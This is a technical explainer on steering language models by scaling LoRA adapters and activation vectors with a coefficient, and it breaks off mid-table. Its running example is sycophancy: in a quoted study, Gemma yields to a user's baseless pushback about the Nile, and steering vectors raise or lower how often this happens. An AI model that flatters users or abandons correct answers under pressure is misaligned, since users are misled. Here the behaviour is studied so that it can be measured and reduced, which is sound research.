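# Steering language models with a scalar coefficient on adapters and activation vectors

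## What the coefficient multiplies

Steering a language model means changing a trained model's behavior by adding an edit to its internals. The edit can be a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, or a fixed vector added to the model's internal state while it runs. A single number, the coefficient, multiplies the edit before it is added. A larger coefficient makes the change stronger, a smaller one makes it weaker, and a negative one pushes the other way. Papers write the coefficient as alpha, lambda, gamma or c. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses m, which avoids a clash with a training constant also called alpha.

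A scalar coefficient is useful because someone can train or compute the edit once and then adjust its strength as often as they like. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) describes how a company could strengthen a safety edit when a session looks suspicious, without retraining the model or having to cut the user off.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

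Most work on steering describes the inside of a transformer, the standard language model design, using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have tens of thousands of entries in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

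Activation steering is possible because anything that enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 18 therefore reaches layer 19 in the same sum as the model's own computations.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. For a token i with logit z_i,

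p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Dividing the probability of token i by that of token j cancels the sum, so log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j. Adding a fixed amount to the gap between two logits therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by a fixed factor, whatever the ratio was before.

The same idea works for a whole behaviour. Its log-odds are log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the behaviour occurs. A behaviour that occurs half the time has log-odds of 0, and one that occurs 74% of the time has log-odds of about 1.05. Adding 1 to the latter raises the probability to 89%, and adding another 1 raises it only to 95%. Because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, the same change in log-odds moves them less near those limits, so log-odds are the better scale for comparing the effect of equal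 steps in m. Xu and colleagues measure them by taking the difference between the log-probabilities of two ready-written answers to the same question, one that shows the trait and one that does not.

### The two edits

An edit can change either a model's weights or its activations, both of which are numbers. Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every prompt. The model computes its activations, including the residual stream, from the weights and the prompt.

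The activation edit takes the residual stream h at some layer and adds a multiple of a steering vector v:

h → h + m v

The vector v is usually a difference of means, the average activation on examples with a trait minus the average on examples without it. Adding v does not change the model's weights, so skipping the addition undoes the edit.

The weight edit starts from fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and each fine-tuned variant then takes up as much storage as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper version. They freeze a weight matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, and train two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it can be very small. A square matrix 12,288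 wide, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. For the whole of GPT-3 the stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. With a coefficient in front, the edit is

W → W + m BA

B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. During training, a constant, LoRA alpha divided by r, also multiplies the product of B and A. BA in the formula already includes this constant, and the coefficient m multiplies the result after training.

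A steering vector adds the same m v to every token it is applied to, in every prompt. In the scheme of Xu and colleagues, this amounts to changing a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds regardless of its input. An adapter adds m BAx, which depends on the input x. At rank 1, for example, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so BAx equals (a·x) b. The adapter always adds the direction b, but the amount depends on how well the input lines up with a.

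### Where the edits came from

Researchers began scaling weight edits slightly before they scaled activation edits. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, called the difference a task vector, and added it back after multiplying it by a coefficient or reversing its sign. A year later Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, did much the same with activations. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference in activations, multiplied it by what they called an injection coefficient, and added it while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". The continuation changed from an insult to a declaration of love. Earlier related work included producing smiles in generated images by moving along a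 direction in the image generator's internal space. Work in 2025 connected weights and activations by describing the effect of examples in a prompt as an implicit weight update of rank 1. In 2026, Xu and colleagues wrote fine-tuned weights, LoRA and steering vectors as one formula in m and found similar response curves for all of them. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, showed that a small shift of the activations after a layer's feed-forward part can approximate, to first order, a small update of that part's weights. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argued that steering should count as a way of adapting models, alongside fine-tuning, and not only as a tool for studying them.

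### One edit at different values of m

Our running example is sycophancy, which means excessive agreement with a user, or flattery, usually at the expense of truth. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) built conversations in which a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back without giving a reason. In one, the user claims that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, and the assistant explains that it flows the other way, to the Mediterranean. The user answers "That's not correct", and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, replies that the user is absolutely right and that it is malfunctioning. The researchers built 1,000 such conversations, and the assistant gives in at the end of half of them. They held back a tenth for testing and computed a difference of means on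 the rest to get a sycophancy vector. A sycophancy adapter could be trained on the replies in which the assistant gives in.

At m = 0 the extra term vanishes from both formulas, leaving the original model with whatever level of sycophancy it had after training. Without steering, Gemma gave way in 74% of the factual conversations that a judging model could classify, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in 34%.

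A coefficient between 0 and 1 weakens the edit without changing its direction. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) tests adapters for answering questions about Portuguese well-drilling reports at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. Every strength uses the same trained adapter, so changing it requires no further training. Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), who put small adapters directly into the residual stream in *LARA*, present this kind of control as something that adaptation in weight space lacks. That seems wrong, because a LoRA's strength can also be adjusted after training, as it is in the drilling-report experiments.

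At m = 1 an adapter has the strength at which it was trained, so the sycophancy adapter would give the behaviour that its training produced. A coefficient of 1 has no such meaning for a steering vector, because no training process ran the model with the vector at that strength. Lowet and Kurzeja ran their trained edits at 1, but had to search for a good setting for a difference-of-means vector that makes the model refuse requests, and found it at 0.3. A steering coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector it multiplies, and the values vary widely between studies. Turner and colleagues give a magnitude below 15 as typical, while *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, includes coefficients as large as 500.

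A coefficient above 1 amplifies an adapter beyond the strength at which it was trained. With the sycophancy adapter, the hope is that the model will give in more readily or more effusively than in the replies it was trained on. This has to be tested, because training did not correct the model's behaviour at those coefficients.

A negative coefficient subtracts the sycophancy edit, in the hope that the model will hold to its correction about the Nile. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses positive coefficients on a sycophancy vector to induce the behaviour and negative ones to test whether they suppress it. The meaning of the sign depends on how the edit was built. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, the vectors point towards critical personas, so a positive coefficient lowers sycophancy.

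### A linear edit and a possibly non-linear response

In both formulas, doubling m doubles the edit, but it doesn't necessarily double the change in behaviour. Most of what follows about steering depends on when it roughly does.

The effect of the coefficient m can be calculated exactly in one case, when the vector v is added after the last layer and we ignore the normalisation step that real models apply there. If h is the hidden state and U is the final matrix, the logits are U(h + m v) = Uh + m Uv, so every logit is linear in m, and so are the log-odds between any two tokens. The probabilities are not linear in m. With only two tokens, they follow an S-shaped curve. With more tokens, a probability can rise and then fall, because a token can lose probability even as its logit rises if another token's logit rises faster. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding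 Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model of this type that most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak as m grows and then fall.

Real edits usually go in earlier, and the layers after them are not linear. An adapter that covers several layers has a further complication, which shows up even if one pretends that the layers are linear. Take two weight matrices in sequence, W₁ and then W₂, with edits D₁ and D₂:

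(W₂ + m D₂)(W₁ + m D₁)x = W₂W₁x + m (D₂W₁ + W₂D₁)x + m² D₂D₁x

The last term comes from the second edit acting on the output of the first. It is a quarter of its trained size at m = 0.5 and nine times its trained size at m = 3. With six edited layers, the powers go up to m⁶.

Measurements by Ekin and colleagues fit this picture. They trained adapters for a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model on computer code, then varied m. They measured perplexity on text like the training data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better.

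| m | Perplexity, adapters at six layers | Perplexity, adapter at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

With six layers, half the edit already gives 92% of the improvement, and three times the edit leaves the model far worse than with no adapter. With a single layer, the model degrades much more gradually. Ekin and colleagues suspect that the effect builds up across stacked adapters, though they say they lack a full explanation. The general shape of the curve is only weakly informative, because training lowered perplexity at m = 1 and a low point near there is expected. Perplexity also measures fit to a kind of text, and a trait like sycophancy might respond quite differently.

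In the sycophancy experiments, by contrast, a straight line fitted the results well. As Baez and colleagues varied the coefficient on the vector for factual sycophancy, Gemma's rate of giving way moved by as much as 68 percentage points (R² of 0.95). Llama's moved by only 22 points, with an equally good fit. But the researchers had narrowed an initial wide sweep to coefficients where the vector clearly worked and no more than 10% of the replies were too muddled to classify. An S-shaped curve is also nearly straight through its middle, so we cannot tell from the fit whether the rate or its log-odds changes in proportion to m. Over wider ranges, even the direction of the effect can change. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, sycophancy falls as the coefficient rises to a tuned value, but it does not move steadily in one direction across the full sweep from negative to positive. At ±500, some settings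 damage one of the two models so badly that its sycophancy score no longer means much.

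## Making a steering vector and setting its scale

Interpreting a steering coefficient requires knowing how the vector it multiplies was made. Ostermann and colleagues sort the methods into those that subtract activations, those that optimise a vector by gradient descent, and those that take a direction from a learned dictionary of features. Subtracting activations is the simplest of these methods.

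### Difference of means

The method needs two sets of texts that differ in the trait and as little as possible in anything else, such as the sycophancy conversations that end with the assistant giving in and those that end with it standing firm. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts. Later studies average over many pairs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses 900 sycophancy examples, each a prompt with two opposed answers. The texts without the trait can either show its opposite or be a random collection that lacks it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call these options contrastive and random. With a random collection, the vector will also capture any other difference between the sets, such as all the sycophantic texts being arguments.

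Next, the researcher runs the model on every text and records the residual stream. This gives one vector per token at each layer, so the researcher has to choose which tokens to use. Raj records at the position that carries the answer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) averages over the whole response. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, start from lists of positive and negative words. They average over the tokens of each word because earlier work had found that the last token does not reliably indicate sentiment in some models.

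Subtracting one set's average from the other's then gives v. This cancels anything that occurs equally in both sets, such as the topic, but leaves in anything that regularly accompanies the trait. For example, an assistant that gives in to the user tends to apologise, so a sycophancy vector probably partly represents apologising.

Researchers usually compute v at every layer and choose between them by testing. Raj adds each layer's vector at m = +1 and m = −1 and measures the probability the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour. The layer with the largest gap between the two probabilities becomes the centre of a nine-layer window. Raj then tries nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each layer in the window and keeps the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. The choice of m also depends on how much loss of other abilities one accepts.

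During generation, a program adds m v at the chosen layer every time the model runs. Laurent and colleagues add it only at the latest token. Because the model writes one token at a time, this still affects every new token. Others also steer the prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared the two options on personality traits, including sycophancy, and found no substantial difference.

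### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had two entries instead of thousands, and three questions gave these activations:

| Question | Assistant gives in | Assistant stands firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course of the Nile | (4, 5) | (1, 4) | (3, 1) |
| A date in history | (5, 1) | (2, 3) | (3, −2) |
| A chemical formula | (3, 6) | (0, 5) | (3, 1) |
| Average | (4, 4) | (1, 4) | (3, 0) |

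The steering vector is (3, 0). Its second entry is 0 because the stream's second entry varies with the question, and this variation has averaged out. In a new conversation where the stream is (2, 6), adding m times the steering vector gives (3.5, 6) for m = 0.5, (5, 6) for m = 1 and (−1, 6) for m = −1.

Setting m = 1 moves the stream by exactly the average gap between the two kinds of conversation. The new conversation started at 2, above the firm average of 1, so the same step carries it past the sycophantic average of 4. This shift alone is a poor guide to whether the model will flatter more or start to write nonsense, because that depends on the later layers.

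### Vectors trained by gradient descent

A difference of means describes how activations differ, and nothing in its construction checks that adding it changes the output. Gradient descent can optimise for the output directly. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only v (sometimes with a small constant beside it) to make responses with the trait more probable while the model runs with m v added. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the standard loss is

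L(v) = − Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1}, with h → h + m v)

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced this loss with a preference objective called RePS. It compares a response that contains the target concept with an ordinary response to the same instruction, and rewards a wider gap between their average log-probabilities per token. RePS also trains for suppression, which matters for negative coefficients. At each step they draw m at random from a fixed set, which they found made training much more stable. The resulting vector is trained at several strengths, so its coefficients have a tested range, unlike those of a difference-of-means vector.

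Heyman and Vandeputte used a different training target, the shift in activations caused by instructing the model to show a trait. They trained a vector to reproduce that shift with the smallest squared error. They then compared methods at equal coherence, as scored by a judging model, and averaged the trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. At a coherence of 80 in Llama-3.2-3B, a difference of means scored 46.1, a vector trained on the standard loss 72.5, and a vector trained to imitate the instruction 79.3. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of means scored slightly higher than the trained vectors, with 74.8 against 69.5 for the standard loss and 71.6 for imitation, but it fell well behind when the methods were compared at the coherence that prompting reaches.

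Training a steering vector takes more computation and tuning than taking a difference of means, which needs only ordinary runs of the model. Wu, Yu and colleagues used 72 tuning runs for each combination of method and objective on their smaller models, and 168 on the larger ones.

### Fixing the value of a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction d_f belongs to a feature f, and a number z_f measures how strongly the feature is active on a given token. Clamping sets z_f to a chosen value c, whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow a procedure that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. They encode the activation, replace the one value, decode, and add back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.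 Since decoding is linear, everything except one term cancels:

h → h + (c − z_f) d_f

Clamping is therefore steering along d_f with a coefficient of c − z_f, which varies by token, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount to every token. To bring the feature to c at every token, the edit adds the full c d_f where the feature is inactive, changes nothing where its activation is already c, and lowers the activation where it is higher.

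Choosing the feature is the hard part. Autoencoder training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Also, a feature that is active on texts about baseball may not make the model write about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and filtered for features likely to affect the output. They then tried clamp values from 100 to 575 and tuned the value separately for each feature.

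### Multiplying existing activations

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiplied a few of the model's existing activation vectors by learned scalars instead of adding a new vector. For example, given the prompt "Rome is in", they aimed to change a wrong prediction of "France" to "Italy". Multiplying an activation a by 1 + m is the same as adding m·a, so the steering direction is the activation the model computed for that input. On synthetic tasks, this worked about as well as steering vectors while changing much less of the model, which made it easier to see which components mattered.

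The scalar also has the same relative effect however long the vector is. A factor of 2 doubles an activation, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. But scaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse something the model already computes, so it is probably less suited to introducing a concept that the prompt doesn't call for.

### Why m has no natural unit

For an added vector, what matters more than m itself is the size of the push relative to the stream it enters:

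relative strength = |m| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Here ‖v‖ is the norm (length) of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both norms vary widely.

The norm of v differs between behaviours even within one layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the differences between individual pairs of examples have similar norms across datasets, while the norms of the averaged vectors differ widely. This happens because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. In the two-dimensional example, the three differences point in similar directions, and their average has a norm of 3. Suppose another behaviour gave the differences (3, 1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). Each has a norm of about 3.16, but their average is (1, 0.33), with a norm of only 1.05. At the same m, this vector shifts the activations about a third as far.

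The gap between model families is far larger. In November 2026, Laurent and colleagues published norms for sentiment vectors built from the same word lists in three models. The norms peaked above 10,000 in Gemma-3-4B and near 1,150 in Qwen3-4B, and stayed below 25 in Llama-3.2-3B. They put the spread at three orders of magnitude; the rounded figures imply a factor of at least 400. Model width can't explain this, since the residual stream has 2,560 entries in Gemma and Qwen and 3,072 in Llama. The norm also varies by layer in Gemma, where it rises to a peak between layers 15 and 25 and then shrinks, while in Llama it barely changes from layer 1 until the final layers. The language of the words matters too, and a vector built from Javanese words in Gemma had a norm of about 2,000.

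Still, the coefficients that Laurent and colleagues chose for the three models all lay between 0.5 and 1. A difference of means is computed from the model's own activations, so a model with larger activations also has a larger vector, and the ratio of vector size to activation size varies less between models. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because they tried just three coefficients (0.5, 0.75 and 1) and added only selected entries of each vector.

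With vectors of length 1, this built-in adjustment disappears and m has to carry the whole scale. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses such unit directions and sets the range of m by the average norm of the stream at the steered layer:

| Model family | Average norm of the stream | Range of m | Largest push relative to that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,577 | ±1,000 | 63% |
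| Gemma | 772 | ±400 | 52% |
| Llama | 35 | ±10 | 29% |

A coefficient of 10 is the top of the range for Llama and would be less than 1% of the stream in Qwen.

The number of layers that receive the vector also matters. Adding the same m v at ten consecutive layers would add 10 m v to the stream if the layers did not react. The results of Laurent and colleagues show only a weak link between longer vectors and a need for fewer layers. They compared English vectors with shorter ones averaged over eleven languages. In Gemma and Qwen, the English vectors worked best at fewer layers in 8 of 22 cases and at the same number in the other 14. In Llama, they needed more layers for five of the eleven languages and never fewer.

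### What normalising corrects, and what it leaves

Raj rescales the vectors for seven behaviours so that all of them have the same norm within a layer. At that layer, m = 1 then pushes equally far for sycophancy and for refusal. It still doesn't mean the same thing at another layer or in another model, because the stream itself has a different norm there, so Raj also reports the relative strength. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) builds the correction into the edit:

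h → h + m ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the norm of the stream at that layer. Now m = 0.1 means a push one tenth as long as the stream, in any model.

A single typical norm per layer is sometimes a good approximation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the stream's norm at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, after the first three layers, the standard deviation of the norms was between 1.7% and 8% of their mean. Some layers of Gemma-2-2B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B showed more spread. But these measurements cover only last tokens, and norms can differ much more between positions. In the Qwen model of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the average norm was 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the text the model then wrote. A push of 1,000 is 63% of the prompt average and 119% of the average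 during generation, so a coefficient calibrated on prompts was nearly twice as strong as intended during generation.

Equal relative strength also doesn't guarantee equal effect. When Raj replaced the learned vectors with random directions of the same norm, the behaviours changed far less. The later layers evidently respond more to some directions than to others, and there is no reason to expect two learned vectors to have equally strong effects.

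Normalising can hide disagreement among the examples. A difference of means may be short because the examples disagree about the direction, as in the example with a norm of 1.05. Stretching it to a standard length amplifies a direction that the data barely support, so it seems better to report the original norm alongside the normalised coefficient. Adding a vector also usually changes the length of the stream as well as its direction. Some of the methods in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* restore the original length afterwards to separate the two effects.

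### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

One can also make a model talk about baseball by asking it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a benchmark that compares steering methods with each other, with fine-tuning and with prompting. It uses 500 concepts taken from the feature labels of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2 models, for example "terms related to apple trees". The steered model answers ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. A judging model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

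score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A rating of 0 on any of the three gives a score of 0, so a method gets no credit when its coefficient is too small to introduce the concept or so large that the text becomes incoherent. Wu, Yu and colleagues describe the protocol as using ten test instructions per concept, five to pick the best m and five to score it. AxBench therefore compares methods at their best settings, and a good score doesn't show that one value of m works across concepts.

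Prompting won the first comparison clearly. Heyman and Vandeputte collected the earlier scores and added their own in May 2026. These are the results for concepts from layer 20 of two models:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained vector, original AxBench | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Trained vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
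| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, one m | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, strength set per token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

By 2026, steering had overtaken prompting on these two sets. The best method trains a vector for every layer to imitate the effect of a prompt and calculates a separate strength for each token. Most of the gain came from the training and the extra layers, since the method roughly matches prompting even with a fixed strength. On the 2B model, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction than prompted answers. Steering may also have more trouble beating prompting on newer and larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Gemma-3-27B, where a single trained vector scored 1.269 and prompting scored 1.547.

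Jørgensen and Hansen chose better features for sparse autoencoders and came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, though they still fell short of prompting. Part of the sparse autoencoders' poor first result was therefore due to the choice of features. Vectors and adapters can also perform similarly. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, an adapter that shifts activations came within 6% of a LoRA's steering performance. That study judged answers of 64 tokens, while AxBench uses 128, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

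AxBench is a weaker guide to traits like sycophancy, because getting a model to mention apple trees in an answer about something else is a different task from changing how it responds to pressure. The scores also allow considerable damage to the text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) kept only the concepts on which every method reached a minimum rating for fluency and instruction-following in all three models tested. The ranking of the methods stayed the same at every usable threshold, but no concepts were left above 1.7 out of 2. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench measures side effects only on fluency and instruction-following, so a steered model could lose much of its arithmetic ability without any change in its score.

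## Scaling an adapter, and how it differs from scaling a vector

Unlike a steering vector's coefficient, an adapter's coefficient has a natural unit, which is the strength used during training. This is confusing in practice because a LoRA has a second number that also multiplies the edit.

### The coefficient and the training constant

The second number is LoRA alpha divided by the rank r, which the formula W + m BA includes in BA. Written out, with B′ and A′ for the two matrices as a file stores them, the adapted weights are

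W + m × (LoRA alpha / r) × B′A′

The constant differs between studies. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained adapters with rank 64 and a LoRA alpha of 32, which gives a constant of 0.5. To compare with their own adapters, Ekin and colleagues trained a LoRA with rank 16 and the same alpha, which gives 2. Omitting the constant and adding plain B′A′ would run the rank-64 adapters at m = 2 and the rank-16 one at m = 0.5.

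B′A′ is divided by r because it is a sum of r terms, each a column of B′ times a row of A′. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that without the division, doubling the rank would roughly double the edit, and every change of rank would require a new learning rate. This holds if the terms mostly point the same way. Unrelated terms partly cancel, so their sum grows only with √r, which may be why the guide also reports that dividing by √r is more stable at ranks of 64 and above.

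Changing LoRA alpha also scales a trained adapter. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) does this while keeping both matrices fixed. This is the same as setting m to the new alpha divided by the old one.

Changing LoRA alpha before training affects how fast the matrices learn, so it can lead to a different adapter, whereas m only rescales an adapter that already exists. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prove an exact link between LoRA alpha and learning rate for LoRA+, a variant that gives B a higher learning rate than A. For an idealised form of Adam, the usual training algorithm, LoRA+ with a learning-rate ratio of 4 produces the same weights at every step as plain LoRA with four times the LoRA alpha.

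### Scaling one matrix, and choosing m

To scale the edit by m, one has to multiply either B or A by m and leave the other alone. Multiplying both gives

(mB)(mA) = m² BA

With this mistake, m = 0.5 leaves a quarter of the edit, m = 2 quadruples it, and m = −1 leaves it unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, noticed the last case when reversing adapters, so they negated only B. Their formula for a weighted reversal still multiplies all the parameters by the weight, which would square the weight if taken literally.

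The model uses only the product BA, so doubling B and halving A leaves the edit unchanged. More generally, as Li and colleagues describe, replacing B with BG⁻¹ and A with GA gives the same product for any invertible r × r matrix G. The size of A or B alone is therefore a poor measure of an adapter's strength.

Changing m needs no training, so *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* could compare strengths at every saved training checkpoint. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) picks m by testing 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on calibration data. It takes the largest value for which the measured rate of regressions stays within 10%, with a statistical margin, at that value and every smaller one. Of 24 checkpoints, 17 kept m = 1, six got 0.75 and one got 0.5. On average this beat the starting model by 8 points. The value of m mattered,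 but tuning it separately for each adapter added only 0.38 points over setting m = 0.75 everywhere, a difference that could easily be chance.

An adapter's strength can be changed even after merging, which means adding its edit, BA, to the weights W to save computation. Anyone who kept the adapter file can add (m − 1)BA to the merged weights to get W + m BA, apart from rounding. This contradicts Ekin and colleagues, who write that merging makes the strength permanent.

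### Subtracting one adapter from another

A sycophancy adapter trained on replies in which the assistant gives in would also learn the format and tone of those conversations. One way to remove this is to train a control adapter on similar conversations without the sycophancy and subtract it. The difference is itself a LoRA:

B₁A₁ − B₂A₂ = [B₁, −B₂] × [A₁ stacked on A₂]

To multiply the combined matrix [B₁, −B₂] by the stacked matrix [A₁; A₂], we multiply B₁ by A₁ and −B₂ by A₂, then add the products to get B₁A₁ − B₂A₂. If B₁ and B₂ each have r columns, the combined matrix has 2r columns and the stacked matrix has 2r rows. The result is exactly a LoRA of rank 2r, and it requires no retraining.

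Suppose two rank-1 adapters edit the same 2 × 2 matrix. The first edit is the column (1, 0) times the row (1, 2), and the second is the column (0, 1) times the row (3, 1). With rows separated by semicolons, the edits are (1, 2; 0, 0) and (0, 0; 3, 1), so their difference is (1, 2; −3, −1). This difference has rank 2 because neither row is a multiple of the other. Subtracting the columns and rows separately gives the column (1, −1) and the row (−2, 1), whose product is a different matrix, (−2, 1; 2, −1).

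The true rank can be lower than 2r if the adapters overlap, and it is 0 if they are identical. Two adapters of rank 4 with a LoRA alpha of 8 each have a training constant of 8/4 = 2. Their difference has rank 8, so it needs a LoRA alpha of 16 to keep the same constant. If the original constants differ, one should multiply each into its own B before joining the matrices.

Lowet and Kurzeja built their constitutional adapters this way. They trained one rank-4 adapter on documents about an AI acting on a written set of principles and another on value-free documents about "careful work". Near-identical pipelines produced the two sets of about 18,000 documents, and both adapters started from the same initial matrices. The subtraction was meant to cancel what the two sets had in common, such as register and format. They then multiplied the rank-8 difference by m. The arithmetic is exact for the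 weights, but a model is not linear in its weights, so its behaviour may not split as neatly into a shared part and a constitutional part.

Their other kind of edit can't be subtracted parameter by parameter. It adds f(h) = ReLU(w·h + c) v to the stream, where w, c and v are learned. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into 0, so the edit switches off on some inputs, and the two edits may switch off on different ones. Lowet and Kurzeja therefore calculated both on the same stream and scaled the difference:

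h → h + m [f₁(h) − f₂(h)]

This edit is non-linear in the input but, at the layer where it acts, still linear in m.

### Moving between two adapters

Instead of subtracting a control, one can move gradually from one adapter to another:

W + (1 − m) B₁A₁ + m B₂A₂ = (W + B₁A₁) + m (B₂A₂ − B₁A₁)

The right-hand side shows that interpolation scales the difference between two adapters, starting from the model with the first one attached. The model has the first adapter at m = 0 and the second at m = 1. Usually, no value of m gives the original model.

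Zhang and colleagues interpolated the A matrices and the B matrices separately. At m = 0.5, multiplying the averaged matrices gives

¼ (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

The middle terms combine one adapter's B with the other's A, which were never trained together. If both adapters have the same A, the expression reduces to ½ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂), which is the correct midpoint. In the experiments, both adapters started from the same A, which probably helped to the extent that their A matrices stayed similar during training. One experiment merged adapters for RTE and MNLI, two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. The merged adapter averaged 82.5% across the two datasets, compared with 81.3% for the better of the original adapters, but on each dataset it scored slightly below the adapter trained on that dataset.

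Interpolation has a better chance of working when both models come from the same starting model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for the midpoint. If θ₁ and θ₂ are all the weights of the two models, the loss at the midpoint is at most

average of the two losses + (L / 8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so two models fine-tuned from the same starting point are close together and the extra term is small.

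The bound applies only when m is between 0 and 1. At m = 2, the formula adds the second adapter twice and subtracts the first. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, tested an interpolation method of this kind on formality and explanation difficulty. All the quality scores collapsed at values like −1 and 2, so the method could not produce text more formal than its formal training examples.

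### Two edits in one formula

Vectors and adapters fit into a single formula from Xu and colleagues, in which an edit changes the affine map Wh + b, where b is the bias, to

h → (W + m ΔW) h + (b + m Δb)

| Edit | What it changes | What it adds to the output | Numbers stored for a 4,096-wide square matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | b only | m v | 4,096 |
| LoRA of rank 8 | W only | m BAh | 65,536 |
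| Ordinary fine-tuning of the layer | W and b | m (ΔW h + Δb) | about 16.8 million |

All three are linear in m at the layer where they act, but they differ in how they depend on h.

In the two-dimensional example, the sycophancy vector was (3, 0). Compare it with a made-up rank-1 LoRA whose column b is (1, 0) and whose row a is (1, −0.25):

| Stream h | Vector adds, at m = 1 | LoRA adds, at m = 1 |
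|---|---|---|
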